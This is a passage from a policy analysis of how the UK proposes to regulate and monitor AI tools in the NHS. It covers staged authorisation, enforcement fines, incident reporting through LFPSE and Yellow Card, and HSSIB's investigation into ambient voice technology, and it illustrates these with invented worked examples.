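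Hughes also complained that organisations keep solving the same problems separately. In February the charity had asked for feedback between developers, regulators and healthcare providers, and Katzenbach and Flashman had called for organisations to share data about bias and about models whose performance drifts. In November Hughes offered the charity's own Patient Safety and AI Networks, which are on the hub and are for the companies that build AI and the NHS staff who buy it. She wanted members to share knowledge, influence policy and "talk openly in a safe space".

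The networks overlap with the Commission's planned repository of emerging practice, which hospitals could use if they shared their own methods. Hospitals are likely to put their successes in an official repository. A nurse might be more willing to tell a charity's network about a failed pilot, particularly if her managers had not approved it. But suppliers are also members of the networks, so a hospital may hesitate to criticise a product in front of its maker, and the maker may see the other members as customers.

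Before Hughes introduced the networks, the charity held its first Patient Safety and AI roundtable in London in October 2026. About 70 people attended its two workshops. Shane Tickell, who chairs the health and social care council of the trade association techUK, gave the industry's perspective in the morning. Rob Harrison, policy lead in the Commission's secretariat at the MHRA, explained the recommendations in the afternoon. Hughes described patient safety as a matter for whole systems, not just clinical safety, much as the charity had in February.

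## Whether AI tools should be used before the evidence is complete

Patient Safety Learning wants the NHS to adopt AI no faster than is safe. This position does not specify how much a hospital should know about a tool before using it on patients, which the Commission proposes to address through staged authorisation.

### How staged authorisation would work

In its press release, the MHRA compares the scheme to L-plates, the signs that learner drivers in Britain must display on their cars. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under "close supervision and tight guardrails". If it proved safe and performed well in real use, it would get fuller authorisation.

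Suppose a company has software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The software has done well on stored images, but no hospital has used it. The company would first get limited permission. It would then need partners, which according to HTN could be healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. The partner hospitals would use extra risk controls. HTN does not list any, but an obvious one would be to have a radiologist also read every X-ray. Meanwhile, the hospitals and the company would gather evidence for full authorisation, such as how many cancers the software missed and how many healthy patients it flagged. If the results were good enough, any hospital could buy it.

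The MHRA would introduce the scheme, so it would presumably grant the first permission. But neither its press release nor HTN's account identifies who would later widen, keep or withdraw that permission. It could be the MHRA or one of the approved bodies that already check devices before sale. It would be sensible for the decision to rest with someone other than the company or the hospital using the software, just as an examiner, rather than the instructor, tests a learner driver. The company wants full permission, and a hospital that has spent a year fitting the software into its clinics may not want to lose it.

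The two accounts also give no limit on the number of patients or hospitals in the first stage, no duration and no standard that a product must meet to leave it. The hardest case is probably a product with ambiguous results. There would be no grounds to withdraw it or to widen its use, so it might stay in the first stage for years and become routine without ever meeting a standard. A time limit would force a decision on whether to withdraw the product or allow wider use.

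### Why some evidence has to come later

An AI tool's performance varies between hospitals and changes with updates, so testing before sale cannot show how it will behave everywhere. The Commission argues, in a passage quoted by HTN, that as devices adapt more, it will become "more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before they reach the market.

Even if the software never changed, testing before sale could also miss rare errors because trials are small. If software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 2,000, there is a 78 percent chance that no such mistake will occur in a trial of 500 patients. The company would need about 6,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A few busy hospitals could reach that number in months of ordinary use.

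Waiting can also harm patients. If radiologists find 80 of every 100 lung cancers on their own and 90 with AI software, each year of further testing delays diagnosis for ten of every 100 patients with the disease. Stephen Harden, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said in the MHRA press release that gaps in the regulations had kept AI from fulfilling its potential. He was particularly pleased by the support for monitoring, which he thought would give doctors the confidence to use AI.

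The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the software working. Until someone has tested it properly, nobody knows whether the radiologists using it will find 90 cancers or 75, so waiting may protect the patients it seems to harm.

### What the first patients would risk

Under staged authorisation, the first patients bear a risk so that later patients can have a better-understood product. People in clinical trials do the same, but they normally agree to it. The Commission wants patients to be able to opt out of the use of AI in their care "where possible or appropriate", according to the Press Association story *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* (Coates, 2026). That wording gives hospitals a lot of discretion. Patients can easily opt out of letter-writing software, because the doctor can type the letter, but it is harder for them to opt out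 of software that ranks a whole department's scans by urgency.

The HRA's request for clarity about what counts as research becomes pressing when hospitals use an AI tool while still gathering evidence about it. If gathering evidence from the first patients is research, a hospital will usually need ethical review and often the patients' consent. If it is only a service evaluation, patients may never learn that the tool is still being evaluated.

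Monitoring would also have to work from the first day, which is difficult for some errors. When software wrongly clears an X-ray, nothing immediately reveals the mistake. Suppose it reads 10,000 X-rays and clears 9,000 as normal, including ten that show cancer. If radiologists recheck 500 of the cleared images, they will more likely than not find none of the ten. The first sign of the error may then be a patient who returns a year later with advanced disease, when the product might already have full authorisation.

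Radiologists could avoid this by reading every image themselves during the first stage. But the hospital may have wanted the software to save time, which it wouldn't do during this stage, so managers would be tempted to end the double reading early.

ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, identified the same difficulty in its submission to the Commission's call for evidence. It argued that software causes harm indirectly, through misleading outputs, too much trust, bias or drift. It said regulators therefore need to monitor performance and analyse data from real use, and cannot wait for "smoking gun" events.

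Hospitals differ from one another, which is a reason to gather evidence in real use but also limits what the first stage can prove. Hospitals that can show they are ready for AI are likely to be better staffed and better equipped than the rest. If the X-ray software does well in three of them, that is only modest evidence of how it would do in a hospital with old scanners and two vacant radiology posts. It would be safer to extend permission to a few hospitals of each kind before extending it to all.

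How well patients are protected depends partly on how much evidence a product needs to enter the first stage. In the foreword to the Commission's report, which the MHRA published, the chair and deputy chair say they want to keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". Adding a supervised stage to all the present tests would protect patients more, but replacing some of those tests with it would give the first patients earlier access with less protection. The press release promises "world-first access to promising new models", which suggests that the supervised stage would replace some tests, though it also promises careful control of risk at every step.

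Neither safety body has taken a clear position on whether AI tools should be used before the evidence is complete. Rosie Benneyworth of HSSIB said the Commission's vision of a "safe, fast and trusted" framework reflects the need to balance innovation with patient safety and public confidence, but she did not discuss fines or evidence gathered after sale. HSSIB's oxygen investigators wanted user testing before sale. This would still be useful under staged authorisation, because a mock clinic can show whether tired doctors overlook the software's errors without putting the first patients at risk.

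Flashman did not judge the scheme in his summary. If the first stage stayed small, the scheme could provide the real-world evaluation that he and Katzenbach had wanted. The charity could then support it without contradicting itself, but would have reason to object if the first stage covered half the hospitals in England.

### How fines would support monitoring

Companies have a reason not to monitor their products closely, because they may find faults that reduce sales. The Commission proposes stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA to make companies take monitoring and reporting seriously.

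HTN reports that the proposed fines would apply to manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements, while Coates describes fines for those that fail to comply "and put patients at risk". Under Coates's narrower version, a company that skipped its monitoring might argue that its product had been safe all along. The MHRA could reply that nobody can know this without monitoring, but it would be better if the MHRA didn't have to win that argument each time.

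Neither account gives the size of the fines, which affects whether companies have a financial reason to monitor their tools. Suppose monitoring costs a company £200,000 a year and the MHRA catches one in ten of the companies that skip it. Leaving aside damage to the company's reputation, the fine would have to exceed £2 million for skipping to cost more than monitoring on average. If the MHRA caught half of them, the fine would only have to exceed £400,000.

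During the first stage of authorisation, the MHRA would have a simpler sanction than a fine: it could refuse to let a product advance until the company handed over the evidence. Once the product had full authorisation, the company would have much less to gain by cooperating. Fines are therefore most useful later, when the product is used on far more patients and people are less keen to check it.

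If the MHRA fined companies whenever they reported a decline in a product's performance, they would report fewer declines. It would do better to fine companies that don't monitor performance or that hide what they find, and to treat an honest report as a reason to fix the product.

Some of the pressure for enforcement came from industry. ABHI complained that enforcement has been "especially low-visibility" for products whose manufacturers declare their own compliance, and argued that regulation without credible enforcement "loses its levelling function". A trade association has reason to want enforcement, because a company that pays for proper monitoring can lose business to a cheaper rival that does not.

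Fines on manufacturers cannot solve the whole problem, however, because a company cannot report a missed diagnosis it does not know about. The hospital is usually the first to learn that a patient whose X-ray looked normal had cancer. The contracts that the Commission wants between manufacturers and hospitals could require hospitals to report such cases to manufacturers. Coates also reports a proposal to share early warnings about devices more quickly with healthcare providers and the public, which would help hospitals that had not yet noticed a fault.

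### What the call for evidence found

Anyone could answer the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), and every question was optional. Of the 761 responses, 511 came from individuals, 238 from organisations, and the rest from respondents who did not specify. Most of the individuals were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals.

The respondents chose to take part, so they probably care more about AI than most people do and may have stronger opinions. The percentages therefore don't measure national opinion. The MHRA (2026) calls its account of the results a "neutral, descriptive summary" and warns that it does not represent conclusions about how well the current system performs.

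Overall, 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current framework sufficiently ensures safety and performance, but opinions differed between groups. The share was 81 percent among patients and the public, and the lowest share in any group was 58 percent. Among patients and the public, 46 percent disagreed strongly, compared with 5 percent of industry respondents. The overall share would have been lower if the call had attracted more companies and fewer patients.

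Opinions on post-market surveillance were more uniform, with between 61 and 68 percent of each group considering the current framework insufficient. Industry respondents were the most likely to call it sufficient, but only 23 percent did. This agreement is more persuasive than the 73 percent figure because it does not depend much on which groups responded.

A patient may find the framework insufficient because its rules on clinical evidence demand too little, while a manufacturer may find it insufficient because those rules are too vague to follow. When the MHRA asked about the framework's effect on innovation, 77 percent of patients and the public thought it too loose or somewhat loose, but 65 percent of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose", while healthcare providers, the organisations that employ them,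 leaned towards "restrictive".

In their written answers, respondents wanted monitoring to be continuous, to confirm that products perform well in real settings and to track any decline. One public body wanted manufacturers or regulators to investigate the root causes of errors, including missed diagnoses and near misses. A member of the public criticised the present approach as "manufacturer-led" and "largely reactive", and an industry organisation also wanted to move away from reacting to incidents. Others wanted assurance that a system was safe to deploy and met a real clinical need before anyone discussed monitoring. A medical royal college wrote that "speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety".

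The call for evidence included no policy question about staged authorisation, so it doesn't show whether respondents would support it. Some of their answers suggest that privacy could be a difficulty, because the scheme depends on manufacturers learning what happens to patients, and respondents worried that surveillance would give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential records. Among patients and the public, 82 percent thought the current rules on data governance and privacy were insufficient. Hospitals could reduce the problem by analysing the records themselves and sending manufacturers only totals, but they would need staff to do this, and manufacturers would find it harder to learn why their software failed.

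### What the government promised

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out initial next steps for each. On staged authorisation, the government committed only to exploring new pathways that would let the NHS use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while it gathers more evidence. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that a full roadmap, with timelines and responsibilities for all 44, is due by spring 2027. The MHRA will also consult in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them by risk.

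*UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, welcomed the commitment to monitor AI throughout its use and to provide clear routes to redress. Her approval is unsurprising, since she helped write the recommendations.

The firmest promise with an early date is the MHRA's commitment to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI-enabled medical devices. The draft had not been published by 28 October, when Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) repeated the deadline.

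This guidance will affect staged authorisation too. If the company updates its X-ray software after 4,000 of the first 6,000 patients, most of its evidence will come from a version that hospitals no longer use. The MHRA would have to decide which updates are small enough for the earlier results to count. If it is too strict, companies may delay useful fixes until they have full authorisation. If it is too lenient, it could fully authorise a product based on an earlier version's results.

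The MHRA can draw on some practical experience from AI Airlock, the testing programme it launched in 2024. NHS England used the programme to try out regulatory ideas on a tool built on a large language model, which is AI that generates text. Templeman-Coleman (2026) writes in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* that the aim was to design updates in advance so that future rules could allow more frequent and rapid changes. Templeman-Coleman is a delivery manager at NHS England, so this is a participant's account, not an outside evaluation. The programme's second phase also contributed to the Commission's evidence, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

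Applications for the third phase, on monitoring devices in use, opened only in October, so the results will come too late for the December draft. They could still influence the final guidance and the design of staged authorisation. Alastair Denniston, the Commission's chair, told Healthcare Today that this phase puts the lifecycle approach into action "from day one". That slightly overstates its effect, because the MHRA will be testing monitoring methods, and hospitals that buy AI software this winter will still do so under the existing rules.

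## Whether harm from AI will be reported and recognised

Hospitals still depend on people to notice and report when an AI tool has harmed someone, whatever new monitoring methods the MHRA tests. In the earlier example, a hospital letter drafted by software wrongly told a GP that a patient was still taking apixaban, and the GP renewed the prescription. If the patient bleeds again, she, the GP or a hospital doctor could discover the mistake, and they might report it to different places or not at all.

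### Where a report goes today

The GP or the hospital doctor could record the incident in LFPSE. According to NHS North East London's *LFPSE Introductory Guide v2.0* (2025), the NHS encourages all healthcare staff in England to record events that harmed a patient or could have done. Staff in larger organisations usually use their hospital's risk management software, which passes the record to LFPSE. Others can use the LFPSE website. In April 2025 the NHS was still using an older system, the Strategic Executive Information System, while it prepared a new version of LFPSE to replace it.

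Staff don't have to record most incidents. NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* describes recording individual events as voluntary, except where it fulfils a legal duty, such as notifying the Care Quality Commission (CQC) of certain incidents. The standard NHS contract requires providers to be able to report incidents, but a hospital can have the software to do so without its doctors using it.

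The GP or the patient could also send a Yellow Card to the MHRA, which can look for the same fault elsewhere and has powers over the manufacturer. But the scheme covers medical devices, and some letter-writing software is not legally a medical device. The MHRA might therefore receive a Yellow Card about the apixaban letter but have no power over the software.

The hospital could also contact the manufacturer, whose logs may include the audio the software received and the text it produced. Medical device manufacturers have their own duty to tell the MHRA about serious incidents they know of.

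One accident could leave an LFPSE record about the patient, a Yellow Card about the device and a log of what the software did. An analyst could match them only if all three included the same details, such as the product, its version and the date of the consultation. Without those details, the analyst might count one accident twice or treat two accidents as one. NHS England routinely shares LFPSE data with the CQC so that hospitals don't have to report the same incident twice, but the CQC does not regulate software companies.

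The GP is well placed to discover the error because the patient will probably come back to the surgery, but the GP may not know that the hospital uses the software. Participants in roundtables with professional bodies warned that AI tools introduced in one part of the health service may not be visible in others, according to the UK government's 2026 report on the Commission's research. GPs may also be less likely to record what they find. Most LFPSE records come from acute providers, which are mainly hospitals, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*.

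### Whether the record would mention AI

A guide by InPhase (2022), a company that sells incident-recording software, lists some of the questions that LFPSE users answer. Users record which things, which medicines and what kind of medical device were involved in what went wrong. For medicines, they should include the brand, strength and batch number.

A GP recording the apixaban incident would probably name the drug. The record might then identify the batch of tablets, which had nothing wrong with them, but omit the software that caused the error. The question about devices would not help if the GP assumed that a colleague had typed the letter.

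Even a GP who knew about the software might not record enough to identify it. "Letter-writing software" describes the kind of product but not the company or version. The GP could name the product in a written description, but analysts would then have to search thousands of descriptions for every spelling of every product's name.

It is unclear whether LFPSE now has a dedicated place to record that AI was involved, and which product and version. InPhase's *Frequently asked questions about LFPSE taxonomy V6* highlights several changes in a newer set of questions, including how staff code medicines and delete records, but none about AI. NHS England plans to update the questions to capture more detail about how things go wrong, so it could add questions about AI without building a new system.

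A staff guide from Happy Healthy Lives quotes NHS England as admitting that recording an event may take longer with the new questions. NHS England argued that shorter forms are "not fit for purpose" if they don't collect information that can make care safer. This is a reasonable defence of asking about AI, but a doctor is unlikely to know the software's version number, so it would be better for the hospital's systems to fill it in.

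Someone could also add the version later. NHS England's *Data principles* encourages staff to record basic information quickly and add detail as it becomes available. But a nurse who reports anonymously to avoid trouble with her managers may be unable to edit her report. According to NHS England's *LFPSE* user guide, what people can edit depends on whether they have logged in.

### Why people may not report

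Healthcare professionals who answered the Commission's call for evidence were concerned that staff under-report safety incidents of all kinds, and said workload was a significant cause. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence*, some professionals also seemed not to know that the Yellow Card scheme already covers medical devices, including those that use AI. One asked for a central system that "mirrors" the scheme to take reports of errors, hallucinations and misdiagnoses. Yellow Card could already take many of these reports, if the product is a medical device.

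The professional bodies' roundtables in February and March 2026 had 117 participants from 31 organisations. Participants identified a limited ability to capture incidents and near misses, which are errors caught before they cause harm. At a separate roundtable with the trade association techUK, eight organisations, mostly companies working on healthcare AI, thought the Yellow Card scheme was poorly suited to AI and that reports from clinicians were not enough on their own. Clinicians and companies have different interests, so their agreement deserves some weight. But these were opinions, and neither the roundtables nor the call for evidence measured what share of incidents go unreported.

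There is also no good estimate of how often AI contributes to harm in the NHS. The Health Foundation reviewed research for the Commission on how to categorise harms from healthcare AI. It found 267 records, included 16 studies and interviewed four experts. It concluded that evidence of harm from real use was limited. This offers little reassurance, because researchers would struggle to identify AI's role in an incident if the record does not mention AI.

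Fear of blame may also stop clinicians from reporting harm. A doctor who reports the apixaban letter also discloses that he approved it. Participants at the techUK roundtable worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for errors that software and hospital systems helped to cause. The professional bodies added that staff, particularly inexperienced ones, may not challenge AI if their workplace discourages it. A junior doctor who is afraid to question the software is probably also afraid to report it.

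Other errors go unreported because nobody recognises them. A fall in reports or corrections may mean that staff have stopped looking for errors. Patients may not suspect that software was involved. In an Ipsos survey for the Commission, more than a quarter of the public did not know where the NHS uses AI.

### How a pattern could disappear

All the figures in this example are invented. Hospitals use AI to draft 10,000 notes a day, and 100 of the drafts (1 percent) contain a dangerous error. Staff catch 90 percent of these errors, so ten a day get through. If staff report 5 percent of those, one report arrives every two days.

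That makes about 180 reports a year, or three or four per hospital if spread evenly over 50 hospitals. One hospital might see a wrong drug in March, a missing allergy in July and a scan of the wrong knee in November, and reasonably treat them as unrelated mistakes. The national total would also be easy to miss. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*, the NHS records over 2.5 million events a year, so fewer than one record in 13,000 would concern these notes.

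Recording the product would make a pattern easier to see. Suppose five products each draft 2,000 of the notes, and an update to one of them raises its rate of dangerous errors from 1 percent to 3 percent. Staff still catch 90 percent of errors and report 5 percent of the rest.

| Expected reports in 30 days (invented figures) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All five products | 15 | 21 |
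| The updated product | 3 | 9 |

An analyst who saw only the total might ignore the rise, because chance alone would produce 21 or more reports in about one month in twelve. If the reports named the product, the analyst would see that nine were about the same one. If none of the five products had changed, at least one of them would get nine or more reports by chance in only about one month in fifty, so the analyst would have good reason to ask the company what it had changed.

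The software version matters when a company rolls out an update to hospitals gradually. If half the hospitals had the new version and five of the month's six reports about the product came from them, investigators would know which version to test first, though six reports are too few to prove much. They could not learn this from the dates of the reports, because both versions were in use all month.

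Better forms would still leave out most of what staff know. In the example, staff catch 90 dangerous errors a day and miss ten. LFPSE accepts near misses, but if each record took ten minutes, staff would spend 15 hours a day recording them. The companies at the techUK roundtable suggested building logs into the software, including signs of how much clinicians rely on it. A log could count every correction without extra work for the doctor, but it could not easily show whether the doctor had removed a dangerous error or just preferred a shorter sentence. It would also miss the ten errors that nobody corrected.

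### What the Commission would change

According to HTN, the Commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme and information sharing, and telling patients and professionals more clearly about safety concerns. The Commission's plan to identify AI-enabled devices by version would help most if the version also appeared on incident reports.

HTN mentions no recommendation to change LFPSE. If there is none, that would be a serious omission for letter-writing software that is not a medical device, because staff can record harm in LFPSE whatever the product's legal status. An improved Yellow Card scheme might not help the patient with the apixaban letter.

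HSSIB asked for easy routes for patients and staff to raise concerns. A single form would be easiest for staff, with the NHS responsible for sending each report to the right organisation. Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted a new national system to find patterns across hospitals. It could do that, but a separate form would give busy staff one more place to report. The companies at the techUK roundtable discussed a more promising approach, in which staff report through local systems, perhaps inside the patient's electronic record, and the data is also used to monitor harm nationally. The companies also favoured clearer definitions suited to software.

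Respondents wanted guidance on what to report. Without it, staff could easily overwhelm a reporting system with trivial errors such as misspelt names or, to avoid doing that, report only deaths. The guidance could tell them to report any AI draft containing an error that might have changed a patient's treatment, even if someone caught the error.

Patients also need to know that AI was involved before they can easily report harm from it. In the call for evidence, 83 percent of patients and members of the public and 54 percent of industry respondents thought the current framework was insufficient on transparency. The Commission's proposals on telling patients about AI could therefore improve reporting as well as trust. A line at the bottom of each letter might be enough: "Software drafted this letter and your doctor checked it. Please tell us if anything is wrong." The hospital would then need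 someone to read the replies and record the serious ones, because a patient's phone call to the clinic does not automatically become an incident report.

People also need to hear what happened to their reports. A doctor who reports three wrong letters and gets no answer may not report a fourth. The MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners discussed giving professionals and healthcare providers better feedback about the incidents they report. They discussed clinicians' liability under the same heading. The two are related, because a doctor who expects blame has little reason to want a reply. When the government accepted the recommendations, the MHRA told healthcare professionals that the changes could make it easier for them to give feedback about AI, but the feedback they receive should improve too.

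Patient Safety Learning and the Commission both want better information sharing, but HTN does not report who would match LFPSE records with Yellow Cards and manufacturers' logs. If each organisation shares only what it thinks is relevant, a hospital might send the manufacturer the sentence the AI got wrong but not the version number, and the manufacturer might then be unable to reproduce the error.

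### What incident counts cannot show

The Commission wants a public safety record for AI devices that would build on the MHRA's existing listings for drugs, the interactive Drug Analysis Profiles. The record would help people discover what kinds of error a product makes, but it would be a poor way to compare products.

In another invented example, product A drafts 8 million notes in a year and has 40 reports, while product B drafts 500,000 and has ten. A has four times as many reports, but its rate is five per million notes and B's is 20. Anyone choosing the product with fewer reports would pick B, despite its higher rate.

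To calculate these rates, the MHRA would need to know how much hospitals use each product, and preferably each version. Suppliers of letter-writing software could probably count the notes it drafts, so the MHRA could ask them for monthly totals. For software that ranks referrals, the useful total would be the number of patients ranked, since one hospital may use it for every referral and another only for suspected cancer.

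Even a rate can mislead when hospitals differ in how readily they report. If hospitals using product A report one in 20 of the errors that get through and hospitals using product B report one in five, A had 800 such errors and B had 50. Both products then have the same true rate of 100 per million notes, although B's reported rate is four times A's. NHS England warns that its recording systems cannot give the definitive number of safety events in the NHS, because they count only what people record. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to check a random sample of notes against the audio recordings.

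Changes in reporting can also distort comparisons over time. NHS England advises analysts to check whether a change in the data comes from new national recording requirements. If it added a question about AI to LFPSE, the number of recorded AI incidents would probably rise sharply in the first month, even if the software was no more dangerous than before. A hospital that taught its staff to recognise AI errors would also report more of them, and a public list of raw counts could make it look less safe than a hospital without this training.

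## What safety investigation can add to regulation

Incident reports may show that one product is involved in more incidents than another, but they rarely explain why. The software may be worse, or the hospitals that use it may give doctors less time to check its output. HSSIB's job is to find such explanations, and since August 2026 it has been investigating the ambient voice technology that drafts notes and letters in hospitals.

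### How an investigation proceeds

HSSIB looks for risks that could affect patients in many places. Patients, families and staff can suggest risks, as Patient Safety Learning noted in its July 2025 response to the DHSC review of patient safety. HSSIB also talks to national bodies before deciding which risks to pursue.

HSSIB's investigators can enter premises and demand documents and other evidence. These powers are one of the main differences between HSSIB and its predecessor, HSIB, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*. In the case of the letter that wrongly kept a patient on apixaban, investigators could visit the clinic, talk to the doctor and demand the hospital's records. They could presumably demand the software company's logs too.

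The law also protects what witnesses tell investigators, which is known as "safe space". HSSIB cannot disclose its evidence unless its chief investigator consents or the High Court orders it after weighing the public benefit, according to HSIB's *Reviewing our new powers and how they will impact you*. Suppose the doctor admits that by October he was reading only the first paragraph of each draft. His employer might discipline him, and the patient's lawyer would want to know. The admission could be the most useful fact in the case for HSSIB, because other doctors are probably doing the same. He has less reason to hide it from HSSIB because it does not assign blame.

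As a result, the patient may never learn what the doctor said. She can still ask the hospital for her records, and hospitals have a separate legal duty to be honest with patients they have harmed. But Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, complained in May 2026 that hospitals' lawyers still advise them not to tell these patients the truth. If he is right, she could read a thorough national report on letter-writing software and still not know what happened to her.

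At the end of an investigation, HSSIB publishes a report with recommendations to named organisations, which must reply but don't have to follow them.

### What regulators and courts establish

If the patient had a second bleed, the MHRA would want to know whether the software was a medical device and, if so, whether it met the rules. It could make a device's manufacturer correct a fault, but it would have little reason to ask why the clinic was running twenty-five minutes late.

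The CQC would be more interested in the clinic, because it can prosecute hospitals for failing to provide safe care. Under current law, as described in the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet on proposed legislation, *Health Bill* (2026), the CQC must start proceedings within 12 months of getting sufficient evidence and within three years of the offence. Its enforcement team needs at least nine of those 12 months to investigate fully. These limits could matter for AI because, although a wrong letter may come to light in weeks, a cancer that software missed on a scan may take years. The government proposed extending the three-year limit to five years.

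A civil court would decide whether anyone owed the patient compensation. It would examine her letter and her injury in detail, and the hospital and the company would each try to show that it had behaved reasonably. The judgment might contain nothing useful about a different product at a nearby hospital.

HSSIB would start by asking why a competent doctor approved the letter and how many other doctors would have done the same. The MHRA, the CQC and the court could all do their jobs properly without answering those questions.

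### The investigation into ambient voice technology

HSSIB announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, five weeks before the National Commission reported. National bodies and others had told HSSIB about possible safety problems. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes HSSIB's complaint that national literature and work on introducing the technology had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB also suspected that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were too immature for anyone to be confident of spotting new risks.

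If that suspicion is correct, HSSIB cannot simply take its cases from the incident records. It has asked patients, families, carers and staff to contact its investigators directly. Their accounts are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people with a bad experience are more likely to write in.

HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* covers adult care in acute hospitals. It examines how the technology has contributed or could contribute to harm, what risks it poses, and how people understand accountability for its safety, both in hospitals and nationally.

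The question about accountability is directly relevant to the Commission's idea of shared responsibility. An investigator could ask a consultant, the hospital's head of digital services and the supplier the same question: who checks the quality of the letters after an update? If each named one of the others, the hospital would have a problem that accuracy testing would not reveal.

The investigators could separate causes of harm that look identical in an incident report. In the apixaban case, the software may have transcribed the patient's words incorrectly, transcribed them correctly but summarised them badly, or, if the hospital had connected it to her record, copied the drug from an old medication list. A better microphone would help only with the first cause, and a better model might not help with the last.

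HSSIB will analyse its findings using a framework developed for AI systems in general. Its announcement does not describe the framework, so it is hard to judge. If the framework works for letters, HSSIB could use it again for software that analyses scans or ranks referrals. The report is due in summer 2027, and HSSIB has not yet published any findings.

An earlier HSSIB investigation, reported in May 2026, gives some idea of what to expect. It examined electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems, which hospital staff use to prescribe drugs and record that patients have had them. According to *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), a briefing for suppliers by the law firm Bird & Bird, HSSIB found that national checks did not adequately establish whether anyone was complying with the digital clinical safety standards, which could also cover letter-writing software.

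HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that managing these risks fell mostly to individual hospital trusts, many of which lacked the staff, skills or support to do it. Lessons often spread through informal networks, so they did not reach some hospitals. HSSIB made recommendations to the MHRA on whether prescribing software should count as a medical device, to NHS England and the health department on minimum standards and purchasing, and to the CQC on overseeing compliance. If HSSIB found similar weaknesses with ambient voice technology, the Commission's plan to give hospitals a larger defined role would look optimistic without funding to support it.

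HSSIB has also investigated the electronic summaries that hospitals send to GPs when patients go home. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* reports that information on diagnoses, medicines and follow-up care was often late, incomplete or missing, and that this harmed patients. Ambient voice technology could help hospitals write some letters faster and more completely. It could also fill gaps with plausible but false information, which a GP is less likely to query than a blank.

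Letters were therefore already dangerous before AI drafted them, which makes the investigation's results harder to interpret. As an invented example, suppose doctors who type their own letters make a dangerous mistake in six of every thousand, while doctors who check AI drafts miss one in four of every thousand. HSSIB could find dozens of alarming AI errors even though the technology was the safer choice. Its three questions concern harm, risk and accountability, so they are unlikely to produce this comparison. Researchers would have to check large samples of both kinds of letter against recordings of the consultations.

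### Who gives investigators a role

HSSIB's own claim is fairly modest. In its response to the Commission, Rosie Benneyworth said that by improving understanding of the technologies' opportunities and risks, "we can help support their safe adoption". This aim rather assumes that the technologies will be adopted. It would fit poorly with a conclusion that hospitals should stop using a product for some patients, though nothing prevents HSSIB from recommending that.

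The Commission's shared-responsibility model gives HSSIB no distinct duty, because HSSIB does not make devices, provide care or regulate. The public body that asked for root-cause investigations in its response to the call for evidence wanted manufacturers or regulators to carry them out. Manufacturers know their software best and could often investigate faster than HSSIB. But a manufacturer would be investigating a product it sells, and the MHRA might be investigating one it had misclassified, whereas HSSIB has not sold, bought or approved the software.

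Before the Commission existed, Patient Safety Learning said in its response to the DHSC review that HSSIB's investigations can capture problems across the health system and, "in theory", spread the lessons. But the charity complained that no national organisation has the capacity to turn such lessons into solutions that every hospital can use, so each hospital has to invent its own. If HSSIB found, for example, that doctors overlook changed medicines in a long draft, somebody would still have to design a better screen, test it and persuade the suppliers of forty hospitals to adopt it.

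The charity also discussed how HSSIB should find issues to investigate. It expected AI to help, and mentioned a planned early warning system for safety concerns in maternity services. But it wanted patients and frontline staff to keep their right to raise issues, especially problems that cross organisational boundaries. This is especially good advice for incidents involving AI, because an automated system can only find patterns in what people have recorded, and incident records may not mention AI.

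### Where an investigation may fall short

HSSIB investigates care in England, while the MHRA regulates devices across the UK. Hospitals in Cardiff and Bristol may use the same letter-writing product, but HSSIB would study only its use in Bristol. Welsh patients could still benefit if the MHRA acted on the findings or the company improved its product. They would benefit less from recommendations to NHS England or the CQC, because neither body runs or inspects hospitals in Wales.

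The current investigation is narrower still. It focuses on adults in acute hospitals and leaves out general practice, where the technology is also spreading fast. A GP with ten minutes for each patient may check drafts differently from a hospital consultant.

HSSIB also cannot investigate very often. The government set up its predecessor to examine up to 30 serious incidents a year, according to the UK Government's *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill*, a reply to the parliamentary committee that examined an early draft of the law. That is a tiny fraction of the safety events the NHS records. Although one good investigation can explain thousands of events, many AI products will never be investigated.

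Speed is also a difficulty, because the ambient voice report will take about a year and a supplier might change its model several times before the report is published. Findings about one version's errors could be out of date by then. HSSIB would do well to concentrate on overrunning clinics and doctors who stop checking, since what it learns about those should stay relevant for longer. If it discovered a serious danger in the meantime, it would need to warn hospitals without waiting for the full report.

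An AI error may also leave investigators with less to examine than a faulty oxygen cylinder would. A supplier might delete the audio once the doctor approves the letter, for good privacy reasons. Investigators would then have only the letter and the doctor's and patient's memories of the conversation, which may not be enough to tell whether the software transcribed the patient's words wrongly or added something nobody said.

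Even with the recording, investigators might be unable to reproduce the mistake, because generative AI can write a different letter each time it is given the same conversation. If it made this error on average once in every 200 attempts, there would be a 61 percent chance of not seeing the error in 100 attempts. The investigators would also need the version that was in use that day, which the company may no longer run. The Commission's proposal to identify devices by version would help, but only if companies also kept the old versions and enough of the logs.

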